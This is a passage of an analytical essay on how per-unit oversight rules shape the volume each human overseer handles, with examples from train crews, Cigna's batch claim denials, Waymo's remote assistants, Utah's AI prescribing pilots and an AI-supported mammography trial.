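Every large US railway except BNSF has also adopted "precision scheduled railroading", in which trains run point to point on a fixed schedule instead of leaving whenever enough loaded cars have collected. Most Class I railways began to run much longer through trains as they made this change. The National Academies could not tell whether the new scheduling was the main cause, since it does not strictly require long trains. Its aims included lower labour costs, so scheduling and crew savings partly overlap as explanations.

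The evidence that longer trains save fuel is weaker than the railways suggest. One railway used more fuel in winter, when it ran shorter trains, and attributed the whole difference to length without allowing for the effect of cold weather. Railways also save fuel by using less locomotive power per ton and by driving more slowly, and the National Academies concluded that the savings did not clearly come from longer trains. If they did not, labour savings probably make up more of the benefit of longer trains than the railways imply, although the railways may still have lengthened trains because they believed it would save fuel.

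In theory, a binding crew rule should lengthen trains somewhat, because it makes every train more expensive to run. Let K be the part of a train's cost that does not depend on its length, including the crew's wages, and let L be the number of cars. Longer trains also bring costs of their own, such as the wait for more cars to arrive. If these add hL to the cost of each car, where h is a constant, the cost per car is

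K/L + hL

This is lowest when L = √(K/h). If a required second crew member raises K by 20%, the cheapest length rises by a factor of √1.2, or about 10%, and the railway needs about 9% fewer trains for the same freight. The rule would then multiply the number of crew jobs by 1.83 compared with one-person operation, instead of doubling it as it would if train length stayed the same.

The 20% is an assumption, and a real railway also has to fit its trains into its sidings and yards, but the model gives a rough idea of the relative size of the effects. A per-train rule encourages larger trains even if total freight stays the same. This effect is separate from the absence of a marginal oversight cost. The longer trains undo only part of the employment that the rule creates. Most of the growth in volume per crew member since 2018 must have other causes, and the rule's main weakness is that it does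 nothing to stop that growth.

### What longer trains do to safety and to the crew's work

The railways' safety argument today is much the same as the one that won in 1945. Six Class I railways told the National Academies committee that longer trains mean fewer trains, and so fewer opportunities to derail. They added that length should not affect how often track or equipment fails. The general trend gives them some support. According to the GAO, train accidents per million train-miles fell by about 14% between 2008 and 2017.

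The National Academies looked more narrowly at main-line derailments attributed in accident records to how a train was handled or assembled. At the four largest railways, the rate of these derailments rose markedly from 2019, about when trains grew longer. The rate is per ton-mile, so it already accounts for longer trains moving the same freight in fewer trips. Two trends that coincide for a few years are weak evidence of a cause, but other findings also suggest a link. Between 1996 and 2018, trains of mixed cars derailed 40% more often per ton-mile than loaded trains of a single commodity, and their rate of derailments from human factors was more than four times as high. Much of the recent growth in length has been in trains of mixed cars. Longer trains also tend to have more cars leave the track when they derail.

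The crew also has more to do. If a two-mile train stops unexpectedly, the conductor may have to walk four miles, to the far end and back, sometimes at night or in bad weather. A longer train needs more hand brakes to secure it. The engineer may have to control several groups of locomotives while part of the train is going uphill and part downhill. Software can advise on power and braking, but the National Academies judged it too unreliable to replace training.

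Training has not always kept up with train length. In 2023 a train 11,374 feet long, weighing 15,519 tons, derailed near Williams, Arizona, and the FRA named the engineer's use of the brakes as a primary cause. The railway had certified the engineer on a simulated train that was less than half as long and weighed 4,086 tons. Several railways told the committee that they had not changed their training for longer trains, saying that length made no important difference to the job.

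Union leaders say that crews on long trains more often reach the 12-hour legal limit before they arrive, and then have to wait for a replacement crew and a ride to the terminal. If they are right, some journeys need two crews, so longer trains save the railways somewhat less labour than would be expected from the number of cars per train.

### Reactors and trucks

Staffing rules for nuclear reactors also count units regardless of their size. Long-standing US regulations set the minimum number of licensed operators on a shift according to how many reactors and control rooms a plant has. A plant with one running reactor needs four, including two senior operators, whatever its power output. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has allowed some existing reactors to raise their power by as much as 20%, and these increases do not change the minimum number of operators.

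The comparison with trains has limits. An operator's workload probably depends more on the number of systems and alarms than on megawatts, so 20% more power need not mean 20% more work. The commission also has to approve each power increase, whereas a railway can generally add cars without approval.

Trucks are different because the law limits the size of the unit. On US interstate highways, a loaded truck generally may not weigh more than 80,000 pounds. If that leaves room for 20 tons of freight, moving 2,000 tons takes 100 truckloads and moving 4,000 tons takes 200. As long as every truck has a driver, the weight limit works like a ratio rule, although its purpose is to protect roads and bridges.

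In 1945, Arizona argued that its limit on train length deserved the same treatment as South Carolina's limits on the weight and width of trucks, which the Supreme Court had upheld in 1938. The Court disagreed because states build, own and maintain their highways, which gives them far more control over what travels on them than over interstate railways. Under limits like South Carolina's, a haulier can still fill half-empty trucks, but once they are full, carrying more freight takes more trips and more hours of driving.

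## Shortening the time behind each signature

When a rule applies per decision rather than per train, a firm can raise volume per overseer only by having overseers sign faster. The best-documented example is Cigna, a US health insurer that covers or administers plans for 18 million people.

### How Cigna's doctors signed in batches

In many states, an insurer may approve a claim without a doctor but needs one, known as a medical director, to refuse payment on medical grounds. Regulators expect the medical director to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use their own expertise. California's insurance regulations call for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". Before SB 1120 dealt with algorithms, the state's health code allowed only physicians and other qualified professionals to make such denials.

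In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a much quicker procedure in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, based on internal documents and on former Cigna doctors and executives. Cigna called the system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis".

1. Cigna drew up a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it would pay for each.
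2. After treating a patient, a clinic sent Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
3. Software compared the two codes with the list. If they matched, Cigna paid automatically.
4. If they did not match, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, without the patient's file.
5. The medical director signed the denials electronically in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

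The patient then received a letter with a doctor's signature. Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea, although a former official who helped conceive it thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone".

According to Alan Muney, who led the work, an ordinary denial went through a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna therefore paid for cheap tests, because paying cost less than denying them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. A company presentation estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 new denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If an ordinary review cost $200, Cigna would have lost $65 on each denial. With batch signing it kept nearly all of the $135, and it added the test.

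PxDx therefore made thousands of additional denials worth issuing, besides helping the same doctors get through the denials they already had. The signature rule didn't cause this by itself, because without it Cigna could have let the software refuse payment with no doctor involved. But when a signature took real work, the rule made small denials too expensive to be worth issuing, and it stopped deterring them once a signature took about a second.

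### What 1.2 seconds means

According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month.

At 1.2 seconds per denial, a doctor could sign 24,000 in an eight-hour day. There is no evidence that any doctor did so, and the doctors probably signed in short bursts between other work. At that pace, 60,000 denials would take 20 hours, or two and a half working days in the month.

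Cigna disputes the 1.2-second average, but the claim counts alone also imply very short reviews. According to an internal scorecard, the same medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if the doctor had done nothing else for eight hours a day on each of the roughly 40 working days in those months, each claim would have received less than ten seconds on average, too little time to open and read a patient's file.

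None of these figures shows how many denials were wrong. If the codes clearly don't match and the list is sound, ten seconds may be enough to confirm the software's result. The news organisations found one clear error. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician, although the test had confirmed that he lacked the vitamin. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. One case is weak evidence of the error rate, and appeals were unlikely to reveal many other errors, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

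### Cigna's defence

Cigna (2023) replied in a press release that PxDx was "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm" but software that matches codes. On a longer page, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna said the software checks only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screening, and only after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. According to Cigna, it pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically, and the denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. A clinic can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, or appeal, and clinics in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for the unpaid amount. Cigna also said that the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs, and that medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

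Cigna also says that PxDx largely follows the practice of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and that other insurers do much the same. It says Medicare refuses a bill that lacks an appropriate diagnosis code and gives the physician no chance to discuss the decision with another doctor, whereas Cigna's medical directors review each mismatch and are available to talk. ProPublica says Medicare automatically stops payment of wrongly coded bills but does not reject them on medical grounds. Cigna and ProPublica may partly be describing the same refusals in different terms. The wording matters legally because the state rules require a doctor only when the insurer gives a medical reason, and Cigna's letters told patients that their tests were "not medically necessary".

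Whether PxDx counts as an algorithm matters much less, because a doctor who spends a second on a file adds the same amount of judgment whether the recommendation came from a neural network or a lookup table. Cigna's best argument is that these decisions are simple, that its doctors and other experts put their judgment into the coverage policy, and that a second look at every vitamin D test would add expense and catch very little. If so, the quality of the decisions depends almost entirely on the list, and a legislator could reasonably drop the doctor's review and have someone check the list instead. Patients also couldn't tell from the signature on each letter whether anyone had considered their case.

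### The lawsuit

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other members of Cigna plans sued the company in California in July 2023. Their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna promised that a medical director would make decisions but left them to software. Cigna (2024) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that PxDx merely identified claims the company had a right to deny.

In its March 2025 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. It also found that Cigna had not used PxDx on the claims of three plaintiffs, including Kisting-Leung, so those three plaintiffs could not challenge the system.

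The court let other plaintiffs pursue claims that Cigna breached its duties under federal employee benefits law and violated California's unfair competition law. Cigna had argued that its doctors made the decisions because they signed off on the results. Judge Dale Drozd held that a plan that promises a decision by a medical director does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He rejected the same argument under California's physician rule, adding that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

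This is an unusually direct statement that a signature can be too quick to count. But at this stage the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and he didn't say how much time would have been enough. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admitted it had used PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied most of the other allegations. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

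The evidence to settle this may now exist. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation* both sides filed that month. It lists two remaining plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, who proposed to ask the court by 29 October 2026 to let them represent everyone in the same position, with the last brief due in March 2027. Trial is set for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

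### The productivity dashboard

Cigna's medical directors also decided larger cases one at a time, including requests to approve surgery or expensive drugs in advance. Here too a doctor had to make the final decision to deny, usually on a nurse's recommendation. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reported how the company tracked the speed of this work, relying mainly on Debby Day, a medical director there from 2005 to 2022.

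Every month, Cigna sent more than 70 of its doctors a spreadsheet listing each doctor's number of cases and a "handle time" for every type of case. In early 2022, the handle time was four minutes for an advance approval, two to five minutes for most drug requests and four and a half minutes for a hospital discharge. Cigna said these were the average times its doctors took, but Day and others understood them as maximums.

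The spreadsheet also gave each doctor a percentage score. Rucker and Armstrong worked out a formula that seems to explain it:

score = (cases × handle time) / hours worked

with a separate handle time for each type of case. The formula exactly reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors, and all but one of the others came within two percentage points. In October 2020 Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70% and warned that she could lose her job. For a doctor who handled only advance approvals, 70% would mean 84 cases in an eight-hour day.

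Day was slower than most of her colleagues because she checked the nurses' work. In one file, a nurse had entered a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. In another, a nurse recommended refusing a neck ultrasound when the injury was to the hip. Day said other doctors pasted in the nurse's wording and moved on, which people at the company called "click and close". She repeatedly asked how Cigna measured quality and how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but nobody would tell her.

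Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee. It said it had never heard of "click and close" and that it forbids doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. It said it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing and that the reporters' copy was inaccurate, but did not say where. It also denied that pay depended on handle times, but in a 2019 email Day's manager had named transaction volume as a factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards.

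If the handle times were averages, as Cigna said, using them as targets could push them down. Suppose one doctor takes three minutes per case and another takes five, for an average of four. If the slower doctor speeds up to four minutes, the average falls to three and a half, and that doctor is behind again. There is no evidence that Cigna reset its times this way, but any firm that judges reviewers against their own average runs this risk.

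The handle times also show how much labour PxDx avoided. At four minutes each, 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or about two months of full-time work for 60 doctors. A vitamin D claim presumably needs less time than a request for surgery, so the real total would be lower. Still, Muney acknowledged that reviewing each denial by hand would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

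### What less time does to a decision

The Cigna evidence shows how fast doctors worked but does not measure how speed changed their decisions. Economists have measured this for patent examiners, who decide whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017) did so in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*

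The US patent office allots each examiner a number of hours per application based on the technology and the examiner's grade. The average is about 19 hours. Each promotion cuts the allotment, typically by 10% to 15%, because the office expects senior staff to work faster. An examiner at grade GS-14 gets about half the hours of one at GS-7. Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through these promotions, using data on about 1.4 million applications. They compared each examiner with the same person at an earlier grade and allowed for experience, so lifelong differences between strict and lenient examiners could not explain any change they found.

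Examiners granted more patents after each cut in their hours. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that if all examiners had as much time as a GS-7 examiner, the office's grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points, or nearly a fifth. Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take a lot of work to justify. The additional patents appeared to be weaker than average, judging partly by how the European and Japanese offices had treated the same inventions.

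Promotions are not random, and they change more than the hours. They also raise pay, and at the higher grades they let examiners sign without a supervisor's approval, which could make examiners more lenient. But grant rates also rose after the earlier promotions, which do not bring that authority, so less time is the more likely explanation. The implications for Cigna are less clear, because a cut from 20 hours to 10 is too different from a cut from four minutes to one second to justify extrapolating the 14 points.

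The direction of the effect probably does carry over. An examiner has to give reasons for a rejection, so granting a patent is usually quicker. With less time, examiners moved towards the decision that took less work. At Cigna, the company says that approving a request is far quicker, because a denial requires a closer look at the clinical data and a letter, but a second former medical director said that denying was quicker, because the nurse had already written the reasons. With PxDx, denial was more clearly the quicker decision, because a doctor could deny 50 claims with a few clicks but would have had to open a file to find a reason to pay one.

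### Why a signature is hard to audit

A signature looks the same whether the signer spent a second or an hour on the review. An inspector who pulls a single Cigna denial finds a licensed doctor's name, a reason and a reference to the coverage policy, which is everything a simple signature rule requires. The documents that some lawyers and mortgage staff have signed in bulk also look compliant when read one at a time. The problem becomes visible only when someone counts how many documents the same person signed in a month.

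The most useful record is therefore the time spent on each item and whether the reviewer opened the file. Averages can mislead. A doctor who spends ten minutes on each of 10 hard cases and one second on each of 990 others averages about seven seconds per case, which describes neither group. Inspectors would need the time for each decision and a note of which decisions the doctor signed as a batch. Even then, a long time is weaker evidence of care than a very short time is of carelessness, because a file can stay open while the doctor does something else.

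A second record is the rate of overruling, the share of recommendations that the reviewer rejects. Cigna has published the share of claims that its software pays automatically, but not how often its doctors overrule a proposed denial. If they almost never do, then either the software is almost always right or the doctors are not really checking it. Let e be the share of proposed denials that are wrong and d the share of those errors that the doctors catch. If doctors never reject a correct denial, the rate of overruling is

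R = e × d

Suppose doctors overrule 300 of 300,000 proposed denials, or 0.1%. That could mean 375 proposals were wrong and the doctors caught 80% of them, leaving 75 patients with a wrongful denial. It could equally mean 6,000 were wrong and the doctors caught 5%, leaving 5,700.

Appeals aren't enough to show which of these is true, because so few patients appeal and those who do are unlikely to be typical. A better test is to have independent doctors review a random sample of signed denials with the full patient files. In a sample of 1,000, they would expect to find about 19 wrongful denials in the second case and most likely none in the first.

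## Leaving the overseer only exceptions and samples

Cigna's doctors signed every PxDx denial, but a firm can cover far more volume with the same staff if most decisions never reach a person. Software handles the routine cases, and the overseer sees only the cases it refers, or a sample of the rest. A rule that requires a person for each decision forbids this, but a rule that requires overseers for a firm or an AI system can allow it. Regulators have also begun to permit it in fields where the law used to require a professional for every decision.

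### How many machines one person can serve

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots one operator can run. In *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) calculated it from neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the operator then needs to get it going again.

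FO = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a machine runs alone for 21 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help. During those 21 minutes, the operator has time to help 42 other machines, so one person can serve 43.

Better software lengthens the time between requests, which raises fan-out, but it probably eliminates the easy requests first. If each machine could run alone for 42 minutes but each remaining problem took a full minute to solve, one person could serve only 43 machines.

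The formula gives an upper limit. It assumes that requests arrive neatly one after another and that the operator never rests, so a real operation needs spare staff.

### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo's driverless taxis can send questions to remote assistants, for instance about how to get around an obstacle. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles, as in the example above.

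The match is a coincidence, because the 3,000 vehicles are not all driving at once. Together they covered a little over four million miles a week. If they averaged 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 would be moving at a typical moment, or 23 per assistant. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. Divided among Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides, that is at most 106 seconds of an assistant's time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests.

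Waymo stresses that its assistants advise the cars but don't drive them. They don't watch the cars continuously, and the car can reject their advice. An assistant therefore has less authority than a physician who must approve each insurance denial, and sees only the moments the software selects. If the software misjudges a situation without detecting any uncertainty, nothing triggers a request for help.

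Calculating fan-out properly requires knowing how often the cars request help. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked Waymo and six other companies for this figure, and all seven refused to provide it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Writing for the driverless truck company Aurora, Interiano (2026) said in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the frequency "varies".

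The companies did describe some of the work. In its reply to Markey, Waymo treated operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential but gave both totals behind the figure of 43. Waymo said an assistant typically spends only seconds on a request, and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before anyone answers. Requests grow more slowly than miles because the software keeps improving, and Waymo expects to adjust its staffing accordingly. It judges assistants partly on handling time, as Cigna did with its doctors. At Motional, another robotaxi company, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%.

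Waymo's fleet has grown since then. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put it at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. With 70 assistants, that would be 57 to 64 vehicles each, though Waymo may well have hired more. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported from state data that Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September. Rides are an imperfect measure of the assistants' workload, because nearly half the miles carry no passenger and an empty car can get stuck too.

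### What the law requires of remote staff

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. But in April 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that set licensing and training standards for remote drivers and assistants, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reported. A company can meet such standards no matter how many cars each assistant covers. The rules also let the DMV restrict a fleet's size when public safety requires it, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Some governments, including China's, limit the number of vehicles per remote operator.

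A separate California law comes closer to a staffing requirement. Since July 2026, companies have had to run a phone line that lets police, firefighters and paramedics reach a human within 30 seconds. The law specifies a result, but a company can achieve it only with enough people to answer calls at the busiest moments.

Waymo's example shows how much one person can cover, but it shows much less about how a mandate changes a firm's behaviour. A law that required one remote assistant per company would not constrain Waymo, which has its own reasons to employ many more, because a car that waits for an answer earns nothing and may block the road.

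Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors in real time how busy its assistants are. If they have too much to do, it brings in more staff, passes work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Naito's condition calls for that last measure when review capacity runs short, but Zoox chose the policy itself and can presumably change it.

### When many cars ask at once

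Seventy assistants can comfortably serve 3,000 cars as long as the cars run into trouble independently. If requests keep 35 assistants busy on average, random variation would usually put the number busy between about 29 and 41, and it would almost never reach 70. But if something confuses hundreds of cars at once, the average doesn't show how many assistants the company needs.

This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in already congested streets.

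The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the state regulator, based partly on figures Waymo disclosed. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. If all 829 had asked for help at once and each answer had taken 30 seconds, 70 assistants with nothing else to do would have needed about six minutes to answer them all. By then, the first cars could have reached another dark signal and asked again.

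About 96% of the stoppages ended when the car drove on. Waymo told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that its staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two. The city's filing mentions at least four incidents in which first responders moved vehicles. KQED also wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting stoppages as cars.

The company's phone line for first responders also backed up. Emergency dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to it, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. The city cautions that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut using its records.

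Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Smith suggested a possible mechanism in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. If a company has no good way to sort and assign requests once they exceed its capacity, delays can spiral beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so the order in which assistants answered may have mattered. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

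Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of questions its cars ask remote staff. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, a Waymo director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The company also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but at a March hearing it could not say how many people it had added.

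The change may be sensible, since an assistant probably adds little at an ordinary junction where the traffic lights are out. But Waymo had introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution, and the episode shows how easily a company can change the amount of human oversight when people review only exceptions. It can shorten the queue by hiring people, by improving the software or by letting the same software act when it is less certain. An outsider who saw only that requests per mile had fallen could not tell whether the cars had become more capable or less cautious.

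### From every prescription to a weekly sample

Utah offers companies temporary relief from some of its laws so that they can test AI products under agreed conditions. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which its AI issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the company twelve months from the launch. According to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Physician review loosens in three stages.

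1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
2. From there to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

If Nolla eventually treats 100,000 patients, the first two stages will have covered 0.5% of them, so nearly all of the oversight will depend on the sample. If the physician reviews a fixed number of prescriptions each week, the review will take the same time however many patients join. Sampling a fixed share would make the work grow with the business. The safety protocol attached to the agreement determines which applies.

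Nolla's low price gives it a reason to limit physician review. The service starts at $4.99 a month. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, two minutes of review cost $5, about as much as that monthly fee.

Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, requires a physician to verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. Reviewers then check a random sample of about 10%, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The sample is in effect a ratio rule, since the number of reviews rises with the number of renewals.

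In a third pilot, with the psychiatric provider Legion Health, the Utah Department of Commerce allows lighter review only after the AI passes two tests. Physicians review the first 250 cases before the prescription goes out, and the AI passes if they agree with it in more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and the threshold rises to 99%. Legion then moves to monthly random samples. An AI that disagreed with physicians in 3% of cases would have about a 13% chance of passing the first test but practically no chance of passing the second.

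The state also relies on referrals. In April 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) assured its medical board, which had objected to the Doctronic pilot, that the AI must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a human review. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected to the state that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" under several of the pilot designs. That description of sampling is accurate, but how much it matters depends on what a sample can find.

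### What a sample can find

Let Q be the number of cases in a period and n the number that a reviewer checks. If n is fixed, the share checked, n/Q, tends to zero as Q grows. But if a share p of all cases contain an error, the chance that a random sample includes at least one of those cases is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the error rate is 1%, a random sample of 300 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one error. Volume does not appear in the formula, so 300 cases are as informative about a million prescriptions as about 10,000. (If the sample makes up a large part of the total, the chance is higher.) At four minutes a case, checking the sample takes 20 hours, so a part-time physician could do it every week at any volume.

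The sample helps individual patients much less. The table assumes that 1% of cases contain an error and that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample.

| Cases a week | Errors | Share checked, fixed sample of 300 | Errors found, fixed sample of 300 | Cases checked, 10% sample | Errors found, 10% sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 30% | 3 | 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3% | 3 | 1,000 | 10 |
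| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 | 10,000 | 100 |

At 100,000 cases a week, the fixed sample misses 997 out of 1,000 errors. The 10% sample still misses 900, and reviewing it at four minutes a case takes 667 hours a week, or about 17 full-time physicians. In a small operation, the fixed sample is stricter than the 10% sample.

How much good it does to find an error depends on the kind of error. If the AI overlooks an interaction between two drugs, the physician may need to see only one example. The company can then search its records for the same combination, contact the patients and correct the software, which might protect thousands of people. If the AI misread one blurred photograph, finding that mistake helps one patient, and similar mistakes outside the sample stay hidden. A systematic fault harms more patients at high volume before anyone notices it. If it affects 1% of prescriptions and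 the physician finds it at the end of the week, 10 patients have received the wrong treatment at the smallest volume in the table and 1,000 at the largest.

Reviewers also miss errors, and if they recognise only 80% of those they see, they need about 375 cases for the same 95% chance. A sample is also much less likely to catch rare errors. If one case in a thousand contains an error, 300 cases have only a 26% chance of including one, and a reviewer would need about 3,000 to reach 95%.

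This makes a fixed sample less adequate as a firm grows. Suppose a regulator wants a 95% chance of catching any fault that harms at least 100 patients. Among 10,000 patients, such a fault affects 1%, and a sample of 300 is enough. Among a million it affects 0.01%, and the sample has to be about 30,000. If h is the number of people harmed, the required sample is roughly

n = 3Q/h

For a constant h, this grows in proportion to volume. In the example, it is 3% of all cases at either size. A sample of fixed size is therefore enough to monitor an error rate at any volume, but a regulator who cares about the number of people harmed needs a sample that grows with volume.

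Samples and referrals work best together. A referral can help the individual patient, but only if the software detects that something is unusual. Checking a random sample of the cases it didn't refer is the main way to find out how often it was confidently wrong. If the software instead picks the cases it is least sure about, the physician will learn little about the others.

### When higher volume per overseer is a gain

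So far, higher volume has mostly meant weaker oversight, but it doesn't have to if software does the routine part at least as well as people do. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. If that comparison is sound, a law requiring a person in every car would use far more labour without an obvious gain in safety.

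The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women, screened between April 2021 and December 2022, to this standard procedure or to one supported by AI. In the second group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

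Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet*, added the cancers missed. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening is due or within two years.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
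| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms, as a share of women screened | 1.5% | 1.4% |

With AI, radiologists made 44% fewer readings, so the number of women screened per reading rose by about 80%. They still found 29% more cancers, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The difference in interval cancers was small enough to be due to chance, but the trial succeeded in its aim of showing that AI support did not meaningfully increase their number. Some of the additional cancers found at screening might never have harmed the women, a risk with any more sensitive test.

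These results are strong evidence that volume per overseer can rise without a loss of accuracy, but they come from one AI system in one part of Sweden, and the radiologists were mostly experienced. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the workload fell because low-risk images, as scored by the software, didn't get a second reading. We can't infer from this trial what would happen if radiologists saw only the highest scores, or 300 images a week.

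The Swedish researchers compared the new procedure with the old one and followed the patients long enough to count the mistakes, which Cigna apparently did not do for its batch denials. A law requiring two radiologists for every mammogram would have ruled out the improvement they found. Requiring only one radiologist per clinic would have allowed it, but would also have let a clinic leave most of its mammograms unread by any radiologist.

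## How far liability limits volume per overseer

The most serious objection to the thesis is that liability may limit volume per overseer even if a headcount rule does not. A firm that has to pay damages for its mistakes has a reason to hire enough people to catch them. For example, a clinic that left most of its mammograms unread would sooner or later miss a cancer that a radiologist would have caught, and the patient could sue.

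### How long a firm would choose to review

A small model shows how strong this objection can be. Its numbers are invented for illustration. A firm decides how many seconds, T, an overseer spends on each item, and each second costs c in wages. The machine makes an error in a share p of items. Each error the overseer misses costs the firm an average of L in payments to the people harmed. The overseer misses a share exp(−T/τ) of the errors, where τ (tau) measures how slowly they find them. With a τ of one minute, the overseer misses 37% of errors after one minute of review, 14% after two and 5% after three. The firm chooses T to minimise its cost per item:

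cT + pL·exp(−T/τ)

The first term is wages and the second is expected liability. The firm gains from longer review as long as one more second saves more in liability than it costs in wages. The two are equal at

T* = τ·ln(pL/(cτ))

If pL is no greater than cτ, even the first second costs more than it saves, and the best time is zero.

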